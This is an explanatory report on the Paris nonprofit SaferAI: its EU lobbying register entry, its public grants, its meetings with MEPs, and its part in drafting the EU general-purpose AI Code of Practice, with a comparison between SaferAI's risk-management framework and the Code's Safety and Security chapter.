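# SaferAI's EU lobbying and its part in drafting the general-purpose AI Code of Practice

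## SaferAI and its entry in the EU Transparency Register

SaferAI is a Paris nonprofit, founded in 2023, that works on risk management for advanced AI. This covers how a model could cause serious harm, how likely that is, and what its maker should do about it. In 2024 and 2025 SaferAI took part in writing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (the Code), a voluntary text that companies can follow to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The EU treats anyone's attempts to shape its laws and policies as lobbying, and it keeps a public database of the organisations involved, called the Transparency Register.

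The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Under Article 53, a company must keep technical documentation for regulators, give firms that build on its model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Makers of these models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft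 and tampering. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

Neither article specifies how much testing is enough or when a risk is low enough to accept. Article 56 leaves that detail to codes of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is responsible for getting them written and may involve companies, national authorities, academics and civil society groups. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can rely on it as evidence of compliance until formal European standards exist, while one that stays out has to persuade the Commission by other means. The wording therefore matters a good deal, because it determines what the easiest route to compliance requires.

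### The organisation and its people

The fullest public description of SaferAI is on Manifund, a website where grantmakers with a fixed budget publish the reasons for their grants. The grantmaker who funded SaferAI there in early 2025 describes three kinds of work. SaferAI's standards and governance work covers the Code, a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST, and an OECD taskforce on the G7's Hiroshima Process for AI. It rates AI companies on how well they manage risk. It also researches how to quantify risk, focusing on language models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

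Siméon Campos founded SaferAI after co-founding EffiSciences, a French nonprofit that trained students in AI safety. A 2024 fellowship profile from the Foresight Institute lists him as president and founder, and SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), a page for a Singapore AI conference that April, lists him as founder and chief executive. *Siméon Campos*, an undated profile on the OECD's AI policy site, lists him as founder and board member, which suggests that he has since handed over day-to-day management. He is also a technical expert at ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, and at CEN-CENELEC, their European counterpart. The European role is directly relevant to the AI Act because European standards will eventually take over the Code's role.

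Manifund lists the rest of the senior team as of early 2025. Henry Papadatos, the managing director, has a degree in robotics and data science and worked on the technical side of the ratings. Malcolm Murray, the head of research, came from the advisory firm Gartner and has more than ten years in risk management. James Gealy, the head of standards, was an engineer in aviation. Chloé Touzet, the head of policy, has an Oxford doctorate and spent five years as a researcher at the OECD, where she worked on labour, AI and inequality, according to the European Forum Alpbach.

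Touzet's post is the closest to lobbying as the register defines it. Her OECD profile, *Chloé Touzet*, gives her task as "ensuring that policymakers in France, Europe and internationally promote appropriate risk management practices" for general-purpose AI. Cornelia Kutterer, an adviser to SaferAI, was senior director of EU government affairs at Microsoft.

SaferAI has also worked for at least one AI company, G42 of Abu Dhabi. The Manifund write-up does not mention this work. It would be useful to know what G42 paid, if anything, because a company that makes AI models is a different kind of backer from a charitable donor.

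The grantmaker viewed SaferAI favourably, with reservations. It thought SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management, with good contacts among policymakers. But many of the staff, including Campos, were junior, and most of the experienced staff had worked mainly in neighbouring fields. Working on ratings, standards and direct policy advice at the same time also risked overstretching the managers, and SaferAI planned to narrow its work over the following six months. The grantmaker thought it quite possible that many of SaferAI's initiatives would fail because AI companies were lobbying so hard against safety standards. These are one funder's impressions, though the funder reported no significant relationship with anyone on the team.

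### How the register works

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission run the register jointly. It covers organisations that try to influence EU law or policy, or how the institutions carry it out, including by taking part in consultations or asking for meetings. *New data, more corporate access?* (2025), by Raphaël Kergueno of the campaign group Transparency International EU, put the number of registered organisations at nearly 13,000 in April 2025. His *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026) put it at over 17,000 a year later.

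No law requires lobbyists to register, but commissioners and the Commission's most senior officials are supposed to meet only those who have. Penalties are also weak. In a Euronews report (2025), the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory argued that only a legally binding register would allow meaningful sanctions for inaccurate data. The two groups also run LobbyFacts, a searchable copy of the register that includes older versions of its entries. Errors in the official data carry over into LobbyFacts, so a figure that matches in both may still be wrong.

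Companies and trade associations on the register estimate how much they spend each year on lobbying the EU. Nonprofits did the same until September 2021, when the rules changed. An organisation that represents no commercial interests now instead declares its total budget for the last closed financial year and its main types of funding. It must also name each contributor who gave more than 10,000 euros and more than 10% of that budget.

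This means nonprofits disclose more about where their money comes from but less about how they spend it. If two nonprofits each have a budget of one million euros, and one spends 50,000 on lobbying while the other spends 900,000, both can now enter the same figure. Readers can also easily compare a nonprofit's whole budget with a company's lobbying costs and conclude that the nonprofit is the bigger lobbyist. LobbyFacts warns of this confusion and wants every registrant to declare its annual lobbying spending again.

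Staff numbers are easier to compare. Every registrant, commercial or not, states how many people work on influencing the EU and what share of their time it takes. The register converts this into full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people working half-time on lobbying count as one FTE. The figure is the registrant's own estimate, and it is less clear-cut for an organisation like SaferAI, where the same person may write research papers and comment on drafts of the Code.

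The register also shows meetings with the Commission, but the list is incomplete for the period when the Code was drafted. Until the end of 2024, the Commission published only the meetings of commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general, who head its departments. Since 1 January 2025, it has also published those of other officials with management functions. Drafting began in autumn 2024, so if SaferAI met the head of an AI Office unit before the end of that year, the meeting would not be listed. Meetings with more junior officials are still not published.

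### What is known of SaferAI's entry

SaferAI does have an entry. MP of the Week's *Brando BENIFEI* (2026), an unofficial copy of the Parliament's meeting records, marks SaferAI as registered and links to the register. That is as far as the confirmed facts go. The registration date, category, total budget, financial year, named funders, FTE, list of files followed and Commission meetings in the entry are all unverified. Each has to come from the entry itself, and other public information is a poor stand-in:

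- **Registration date.** The copied records date from June 2026, so SaferAI had registered by then. Whether it had done so while the Code was still in draft is the more interesting question, and the link does not answer it.
- **Category.** A nonprofit would normally register as representing no commercial interests. The category decides which financial rules apply, so it is the field to read first.
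- **Budget and financial year.** Grants give a partial view of income. They do not reveal the total, or the year in which SaferAI booked the money.
- **Staff.** A job title such as "head of policy" does not convert into FTE, and an adviser like Kutterer counts only for time spent lobbying on SaferAI's behalf.
- **Files followed.** SaferAI's work on the Code is public knowledge, but this field would show how the organisation itself describes what it lobbies on.
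- **Commission meetings.** Even a complete list would leave out the lower-level contacts described above.

SaferAI's budget may also have left out the cost of Campos, its most prominent advocate. When the Manifund grantmaker was writing, Campos drew no salary from SaferAI and lived on other grants. If those grants went to him personally, they would not have appeared in SaferAI's budget, although his working time could still appear in its FTE. One planned use of new money was to put him on the payroll, so a later rise in the declared budget might reflect a change in who paid him rather than more activity.

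### Meetings with members of the European Parliament

The Parliament's records add a little information, because its members and their assistants must disclose lobby meetings that fall within the register's scope. They may meet unregistered lobbyists if they publish the meeting, according to Integrity Watch EU, Transparency International's database. The Parliament does not properly link these records to the register.

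Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, met SaferAI on 2 September 2025, with "EU-UK Safe AI Accelerator" as the declared subject. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, met "Safer-AI" on 7 November 2025 about "Funding AI reliability", according to MP of the Week's *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026). The two men co-chair the Parliament's working group on implementing the AI Act.

The McNamara meeting is labelled "not in register", unlike the Benifei meeting, probably because of the stray hyphen in the name. The same page lists "Anthropic, PBC" as registered in December 2024 and "Anthropic AI" as unregistered in November 2025, though both names refer to the same company, so the label is weak evidence of whether an organisation is registered.

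MP of the Week's *Axel VOSS* (2026) also lists SaferAI in an entry dated 1 September 2025, under the subject "Copyright and generative AI". Voss, a German conservative, was drafting the Parliament's report on that subject. The same entry lists more than a hundred other organisations, including Google, Netflix and the Premier League, so this was a mass gathering, not a private meeting between Voss and SaferAI.

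All three dates fall after 10 July 2025, when the Commission published the Code, and none of the declared subjects is the Code. None of the three members lists a meeting with SaferAI between November 2024 and publication. Avaaz and Pour Demain Europe, also nonprofits, each met McNamara about the Code in early 2025. SaferAI's absence is mild evidence that it was not lobbying these members on the Code, but the Parliament has about 720 members and SaferAI may have met others.

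### The public grants

Some of SaferAI's income is public because its funders publish their grants. Three grants from 2024 and 2025 total about $506,000. Two came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises rounds of grant recommendations for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The third came through Manifund.

| Grant | Amount | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $95,000 | Not confirmed against the fund's own list |
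| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $311,000 | On the fund's own list; $111,000 depends on matching donations |
| Manifund, 2025 | $100,000 | Manifund's text fits this sum but does not state it |
| **Total** | **$506,000** | **$395,000 without the matching money** |

The large 2025 award is the best documented. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $311,000 for SaferAI's general support and lists SaferAI itself as the receiving charity, while many other groups on the list receive their money through a separate sponsor. The $311,000 already includes $90,000 that the fund had awarded early.

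As part of the 2025 award, Tallinn promised to match, dollar for dollar, up to 111,000 dollars that SaferAI raised from other donors by 31 December 2025. If SaferAI raised nothing, the award falls to 200,000 dollars and the total for the three grants to 395,000. If it raised the full amount from new donors, the public total of 506,000 dollars omits their 111,000, and the actual total is closer to 617,000. Even the unconditional part of the award was a recommendation, and the fund notes that some recommendations might never become grants.

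The fund's evaluators worked in three groups, and the group labelled "Freedom" accounted for 307,000 of the 311,000 dollars. The main group recommended nothing, but this counts less against SaferAI than it might seem to, because the fund's method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund also suggested that other donors could usefully give SaferAI 70,000 dollars more, or 240,000 if much more money became available overall. These amounts are only suggestions and should not be included in any funding total.

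The Manifund grantmaker had about $125,000 left and gave SaferAI "the bulk" of it. This is consistent with the $100,000 grant that Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant data, lists for February 2025. The site also appears to list an older award to SaferAI from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second round of 2022, which is not one of the three grants counted here.

SaferAI's budget can't be calculated from these grants because they cover two calendar years, they are in dollars where the register uses euros, and SaferAI had other funders. In early 2025 its leadership thought it could use more than two million euros in additional funding, but that figure was an ambition, not a record of income. The declared budget for one financial year should be compared with the grants that SaferAI actually received in that year. If the budget were smaller than those grants, the difference would need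 an explanation. If it were much larger, most of the money would have come from funders outside this list.

The Manifund page states that SaferAI "can't disclose a detailed list of all their funders in public", for unspecified "various reasons". It describes the other funders only as several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety world, and adds that SaferAI might reveal more in private. This is a bit awkward for an organisation that grades companies on how they manage risk.

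The lack of a detailed list of all funders does not by itself break the register's rules, which require SaferAI to name only its large funders. The threshold depends on the size of its budget. With a budget of one million euros, SaferAI would have to name anyone who gave more than 100,000 euros, so ten donors of 90,000 euros each could supply nine-tenths of the budget and stay anonymous. With a budget of 400,000 euros, it would have to name any donor who gave 90,000 euros.

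The same arithmetic can be used to check the entry. Leaving exchange rates aside, 200,000 dollars is more than a tenth of any budget below two million. Unless SaferAI's budget was at least that large, Tallinn's 2025 award should appear in the entry for the year the money arrived, under his name or that of the body that paid it. The Manifund grant should appear if the budget was under a million, although it might well be listed under Manifund's name, in which case a reader would learn little about whose money it was. Any private donor who gave a similar amount should also be listed, whatever SaferAI's reasons for not naming donors elsewhere. The names in the entry have not yet been verified, so it is not known whether the entry passes this check.

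## How SaferAI took part in drafting the Code

On 30 July 2024, the European AI Office invited outsiders to help draft the Code and gave them until 25 August to apply. Its *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024) was open to makers of GPAI models, firms that build on those models, trade associations, civil society groups, academics and independent experts. Everyone the AI Office accepted joined the plenary, the full assembly of participants, and chose one or more of its four working groups. Meetings were online, and participants were unpaid.

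An organisation had to be in the Transparency Register to join. It is unclear when SaferAI registered, but if it joined in its own name, it should have had an entry by the time the AI Office checked applications in 2024. It could have applied as an organisation with relevant expertise, which required evidence such as publications or research projects. Applying as a civil society group would have been harder for a small research nonprofit, because those groups had to show that they represented a wider group of people affected by the Code. SaferAI's staff could also have applied as independent experts, who needed no register entry and formally spoke only for themselves.

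Alongside the call, the AI Office ran a written consultation open to anyone interested. It drew 427 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and these informed the first draft. SaferAI could have contributed to the consultation without joining the plenary.

### Who wrote the text

The plenary first met on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The four working groups divided up the subject:

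- Working Group 1: transparency and copyright
- Working Group 2: identifying and assessing systemic risks
- Working Group 3: technical measures to reduce those risks, including cybersecurity
- Working Group 4: how companies should organise risk management internally, including incident reporting

Groups 2, 3 and 4 dealt only with models with systemic risk, and their work became the Safety and Security chapter.

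The chairs and vice-chairs of the groups ran the meetings, read the submissions and wrote each draft. The AI Office chose them from independent experts who had applied, and they could have no financial interest that might affect their independence. Participants could question the chairs, answer their polls, and comment aloud or in writing, but they could not vote on the text or edit it.

The European AI Office wanted the final Code to reflect the submissions "as far as possible", so the chairs had to choose between conflicting ones. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs warned that feedback included in that draft was not guaranteed to stay in the final Code.

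Companies that make GPAI models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first was held on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out (European Commission, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). SaferAI makes no such models, so it did not qualify for these workshops.

No SaferAI employee appears among the drafters. Campos's August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, lists nine experts for the safety part. Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl led Working Group 2. Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar led Working Group 3, and Marietje Schaake, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung led Working Group 4. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has the same nine names on its title page.

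The European Commission's copy of the third draft also names the four people who led Working Group 1, on transparency and copyright: Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard. Campos left out this group, so he counts nine experts and three working groups, while Malcolm Murray, SaferAI's head of research, counts 13 experts.

### Three drafts and a final text

The chairs published three drafts before the final Code, and participants could comment on each through an online survey.

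| Text | Published | Comments due | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | No confirmed total |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | No survey | None |

Murray counts three drafts of the Code, while Campos counts four. Campos appears to include the final text, because he mentions a provision that was in the first three drafts but not the fourth.

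Participants had little time to comment on a long technical document. They had two weeks for the first draft, and their time for the second ran over Christmas and New Year. The working groups also met after each draft, but not always in time to help with written comments. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), Working Group 2 met on 15 January, the day comments were due, and Working Group 4 met a day later. Members of Working Group 4 therefore had to send their comments before hearing the chairs discuss the second draft.

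The timetable then slipped. The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March. The AI Act called for a finished Code by 2 May, and the chairs were more than two months late. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions plans for extra workshops with civil society groups and firms that build on GPAI models. It is not known whether SaferAI attended one. The published timetable had no further survey after 30 March, so the final text could change for three months without another scheduled round of written comments.

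Sources also differ on the number of participants. The Commission counted nearly 1,000 at the first plenary, and its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives "over 1,000" for the whole process. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, gives more than 1,400.

Henry Papadatos, SaferAI's managing director, mentions "over a thousand stakeholders" in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), while the note about him below the article gives "over 1,400". The higher figure may come from adding the 427 consultation submissions to the roughly 1,000 people in the plenary, but this is a guess, and such a total would count twice anyone who did both. Either way, far fewer sent written comments on any one draft than took part in the process.

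### SaferAI's role and its missing submissions

The evidence that SaferAI took part comes mainly from its own staff. Murray describes himself as a working-group member who contributed on risk governance. According to a note below Papadatos's article, he gave feedback "as part of the public process". The Manifund grantmaker listed the Code among SaferAI's projects in early 2025, while it was being drafted. SaferAI staff very likely contributed, but this evidence doesn't show how much they did or what effect it had.

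Going by their own accounts, the two staff members may also have had quite different roles. A working-group member could attend meetings and comment on every draft. Someone who gave feedback in the public process may have done the same, or may only have answered the 2024 consultation. Neither man makes clear whether he took part for SaferAI or as an individual expert.

SaferAI's working groups are unconfirmed. Murray's subject suggests Working Group 4, which covered risk management inside companies. But SaferAI also works on measuring risk, which Working Group 2 covered, and participants could join several groups. The roles of James Gealy and Chloé Touzet, who head SaferAI's standards and policy work, are also unknown. By contrast, CAIDP, another nonprofit in the plenary, has publicly said it belonged to Working Groups 1, 2 and 4.

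SaferAI's survey responses, if it sent any, would show what it asked for. The European AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the survey form for the first draft, let each organisation submit one response through a designated contact. Respondents rated each measure on a four-point scale, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could also explain the rating, propose changes and suggest an indicator for measuring compliance.

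The form allowed respondents up to 2,000 characters for each answer about transparency and copyright, but only 500, or a few sentences, for many of the answers about systemic risk. A detailed proposal on how to estimate risk would have had to go into a separate document, which respondents could also submit.

The AI Office promised to keep the responses confidential, but several participants published theirs. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group, and ACT (2024), an industry group, released their comments on the first draft. The consumer organisation BEUC released its comments on the third draft as *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). No public copy of a SaferAI response has been found, though SaferAI's own website may have one.

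The earlier consultation might be another source of evidence. In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, the legal scholar Michael Veale asked the Commission to release every submission, but the outcome of that request is unclear. The submissions predate the first draft, so even full disclosure could not show how SaferAI reacted to the chairs' wording.

### The study of what companies already did

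Campos co-authored one detailed public document about the Code during the drafting or shortly afterwards. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with what leading AI companies had already published about their practices. It addressed a common point of dispute in regulation, the extent to which companies already do what the rules require.

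For each measure in the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, the study looked for relevant passages in company documents. These included frontier safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and model cards, which describe a model and the tests its maker ran on it. The study covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

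The study found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures, which makes it harder to argue that the draft consisted mainly of ideas no company had ever considered. It does not assess whether the companies would comply with the law, or whether the Code or the companies' policies were good.

A company can publish a passage relevant to a measure without doing everything the measure requires. For example, it might publish the results of one hacking test, while a measure about testing could require better tests, done earlier and with more documentation. A passage may also describe a promise that the company has not carried out. Companies may also do useful work that they never publish, which a search of public documents would miss. Campos thinks some already estimate risks internally but keep the results to themselves for fear of bad publicity.

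The finding also concerns the industry as a whole, while each company has to follow the Code individually. If 12 companies each followed five-twelfths of the measures, and their choices were spread evenly across the Code, five companies would already follow each measure, but every company would still have to adopt more than half of the measures.

Campos complains in his talk that companies pick different practices and that none is ahead on everything. Papadatos thinks the final Code's requirements on risk modelling and risk estimation go well beyond current practice. The study can therefore support the claim that many measures had precedents, but not an estimate of how much work or money any particular company would need to comply with the Code.

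Another limitation is that the study covers the third draft, not the Code that companies eventually signed. The chairs rearranged the text before July. For example, the draft had a separate commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life, which the final chapter folds into its first commitment. Anyone using the study to judge the final Code would first have to match the old measures to the new ones.

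Campos is the only one of the eight authors whose link to SaferAI is confirmed. The published summary lists the others without their employers, so his name alone is not enough to call this a SaferAI study. The summary appears on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Campos says that Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs of Working Group 2, works there. The study therefore connects SaferAI's founder to the institute of one of the drafters, but nothing in the summary indicates that Ziosi worked on it.

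The date makes it hard to judge whether the study could have influenced the drafting. The institute's page is from 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the final Code. But the study used the March draft, and its stated aim was to inform a continuing discussion between regulators and companies, so it may well have been finished or circulated earlier. It is not known whether the chairs used it.

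## What SaferAI wanted companies to be obliged to do

SaferAI's comments on the drafts are not public, so the best guide to what it wanted is a paper it published in February 2025, between the second and third drafts. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company should manage the risks of its most capable models. The paper is written for AI companies in general and does not propose amendments to the Code, but it covers mostly the same topics as the Safety and Security chapter.

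SaferAI's starting complaint is that AI companies' safety policies mostly ignore what older industries have learned about managing risk. In particular, the companies don't state how much risk they are willing to impose on everyone else. If there is no fixed limit, the risk can rise a little with each new model without anyone having to decide whether it is too high.

### The framework, worked through a cyberattack

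The framework has four parts: identifying risks, analysing them against a limit, reducing them, and deciding who in the company is responsible for what (governance).

Criminals might, for example, use a model for a major cyberattack. The company would find this risk in the published literature, and could leave it out only if scientists agreed that it was negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Testers inside and outside the company would also probe the model without a fixed list of dangers, to look for risks the literature had missed. The company would then do risk modelling, which sets out step by step how the model could lead to the harm. For instance, a gang might steal the model, use it to find a weakness in some common software, write malware and plant it in a large company.

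The company then sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. In the paper's fictional example, the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. If the damage is hard to price, the company can describe it in words, but the probability should still be a number.

Nobody can measure a 1% risk directly, so the company translates the tolerance into two things it can measure: a "key risk indicator" of the danger, usually the model's score on a test, and a "key control indicator" of how well the safeguards work. In the example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the company must protect it at security level 3. Campos describes this level as enough to stop anyone short of a state, including the company's own employees, from stealing the model.

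Suppose, for example, that criminals have a 20% chance of stealing the model in a given year and, if they succeed, a 10% chance of using it to cause $500 million in damage. The yearly risk is 2%, double the 1% limit, so the company has to cut the chance of theft below 10%. If its next model is better at hacking, and the chance of a theft leading to that much damage doubles to 20%, the chance of theft has to fall below 5%. A company that can't achieve this must stop development until it can.

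The real probabilities are hard to find. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts. Cybersecurity specialists could, for instance, work out which task a model would have to perform to raise a gang's odds of getting malware into a big American company by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that linking capabilities to risks in this way "remains challenging" with current methods.

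To reduce the risk, the company can tighten security, filter what users ask and what the model answers, and check who its customers are. For very capable models, it would also need positive evidence that the model is safe, which, according to the paper, nobody could yet provide to a high standard in early 2025. A named senior manager is responsible for each risk, a chief risk officer runs the process without making the risky decisions, the board supervises, and auditors check all of this. Most of this work should happen before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to hurry.

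### How the final Code compares

The final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains ten commitments, each divided into more detailed measures. It follows the same sequence as SaferAI's framework but is often looser about what a company must produce at each step.

| Subject | SaferAI's framework | Final chapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | All known risks, unless scientists agree one is negligible | Four compulsory risks, plus others the company identifies | Mixed |
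| Risk modelling | Step-by-step scenarios | Scenarios and modelling for each identified risk | Matches |
| Risk estimation | Probability always in numbers | Probability and severity, in numbers or words | Falls short |
| Risk tiers | Thresholds derived from a stated risk limit | Measurable tiers that the company chooses and justifies | Partly matches |
| Outside evaluation | Outsiders check the tests and run their own | Outsiders run tests, with two exceptions | Close match |
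| Incident reporting | Reports to regulators or industry bodies, no deadlines | First report within 2 to 15 days | Goes further |
| Responsibility | Risk owners, chief risk officer, board, audit | Four responsibilities, no compulsory job titles | Partly matches |

Companies must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Papadatos considers the list a significant improvement because no company's framework fully addressed all four. Anthropic's left out manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control.

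Risk modelling is the requirement in the Code closest to what SaferAI wanted. Campos thinks it matters because companies other than Meta had almost never published the scenarios they were worried about, which made their thresholds hard to criticise. The Code requires companies to describe the results of their modelling in a Model Report, which goes to the AI Office.

Campos makes the Code's requirements on risk estimation sound stricter than they are. His example is an estimate that someone has a 1 to 10% chance of misusing a model to kill more than a thousand people. The chapter would accept such a range, but it would also accept "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". It does require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could argue that verbal ratings are no longer enough once better methods exist. Campos expects that the AI Office could ask companies to adopt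 good new research within 8 to 12 months. SaferAI has an interest in this because it researches such methods itself.

The company must define its risk tiers by what the model can do, include at least one tier the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it decides what is acceptable. A temporary safeguard would therefore be enough if it brought the risk down to an acceptable level. Campos thinks these terms would stop Anthropic from using temporary safeguards to carry on when its long-term ones are not ready, but that reading is too strong.

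Independent outsiders must test a model unless it is "similarly safe" to an earlier one or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Companies must also give some outside evaluators free access after release, and can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. They must first report an incident within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a major cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

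Commitment 8 covers who manages risk inside the company. Malcolm Murray, who worked on this subject as a working-group member, reads the Code as including a chief risk officer. The chapter mentions one only as an example of an executive who might support and monitor risk management. The example is part of one way to satisfy the measure, and a company can choose another. Campos likewise describes a committee focused solely on risk as mandatory, but it comes from the same passage, which also allows an audit committee. The passage does keep the main point of SaferAI's proposal, that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development.

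These misreadings are understandable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, identifies this measure as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification.

Papadatos writes that companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but the chapter requires this only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The digital rights group CDT had already complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that similar wording made secrecy the default.

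None of these matches proves that SaferAI influenced the Code. Two drafts of the Code predate SaferAI's framework, and both the Code and the framework borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with long experience of risk management. The matches may also come from companies' existing practices. *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* (2025), from the European policy think tank cep, argued that the draft mostly wrote down what large American technology companies already did. Papadatos disagrees that this is true of the final text, particularly on risk modelling and estimation. Campos says that the Code has "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework, but he does not claim that the drafters used it.

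### SaferAI's criticisms

Papadatos called the Code a "massive step in the right direction" but objected that companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. He wants future regulation to set explicit risk limits, as aviation does. The US aviation regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

The comparison with aviation shows what a public limit looks like, but it is less useful for showing how to get one for AI. Aircraft makers can test parts, count flight hours and learn from a long record of accidents. There is no similar record of AI-enabled biological attacks, and a model's abilities can change when someone gives it new tools. A regulator could pick a limit of one such attack in a thousand years but would have trouble showing that any given model met it. Papadatos accepts part of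 this objection, writing that fixed thresholds are still hard to define for every risk because AI risk management is so young.

SaferAI's framework would have regulators set the numerical risk tolerance through a democratic process, and have companies set and publish their own only until that happens. The Code is close to this fallback, but it doesn't require a number. That seems a reasonable compromise for 2025, though it gives a company an obvious incentive to set its limit just above the risk of the model it wants to release.

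The exemption for "similarly safe" models is another possible weakness. A model can skip outside evaluation if it scores no higher than an earlier model on relevant tests and the company sees no new way for it to cause harm and no other reason to think it more dangerous. Campos calls this "a pretty broad ranging clause", but he presents it mainly as a way to concentrate effort on a company's strongest model. More worryingly, the earlier model can count as safe because it was on sale before the Code came out, unless there are reasonable grounds to think otherwise. A new model could therefore avoid outside testing by comparison with one that nobody had assessed under the Code.

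Papadatos also criticised the Code for leaving out models that companies use only internally, which he considers a crucial gap in addressing the risk of loss of control. He attributes this to the AI Act, which he writes regulates only models on the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases.

The chapter's wording partly supports Andrš. A company that signs may proceed with the "development" or "use" of a model only if the risks are acceptable, and "use" includes the company's own. But the model's release is the main deadline for a full assessment and the deadline for the Model Report. A model that is never released might not trigger either deadline, so Papadatos is right about the danger even if he overstates the exclusion.

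His last criticism concerns fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Many leading AI companies spend far more than they earn, so Papadatos fears that they could treat a fine as a cost of doing business. But Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. Losing European customers could hurt a company much more than a fine.

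### The dispute over which risks count

Other critics thought the Code covered the wrong risks. CDT Europe objected that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented harms to people's rights. It thought the third draft was worse because it put risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy on an optional list. Companies had to select such a risk for further assessment only if it was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

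This condition excludes many risks. Weaker models can be biased too, so a company could conclude that bias is not specific to advanced models and ignore it, even if its own model spreads it to many more people. CDT pointed out that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights. It also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it.

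The drafters replied that other laws, including the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, deal better with these risks. CDT answered that those laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. BEUC accepted that the AI Act limited what the drafters could do, but thought it left them ample room to protect consumers better.

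Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models, called for a shorter compulsory list in its commentary *EU AI Act* (2025). It accepted the inclusion of cyberattacks, whose plausible harms developers can describe and measure. It objected to the other three risks because there was no scientific agreement on how to show that a model was safe. It argued that large companies could produce some vaguely relevant tests but small open developers could not. It proposed making the three risks optional until the Code's next review.

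The drafters expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face replied that small teams were increasingly building models as good as the best. The chairs, who shared some of this concern, warned in a statement accompanying the final chapter that hundreds of models might pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to act so that the duties would continue to apply only to the most advanced models.

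CDT got little of what it wanted. All four risks stayed on the compulsory list. Under the final chapter, companies are also to consider discrimination, privacy and other rights when they look for further risks, but the condition about advanced capabilities remains.

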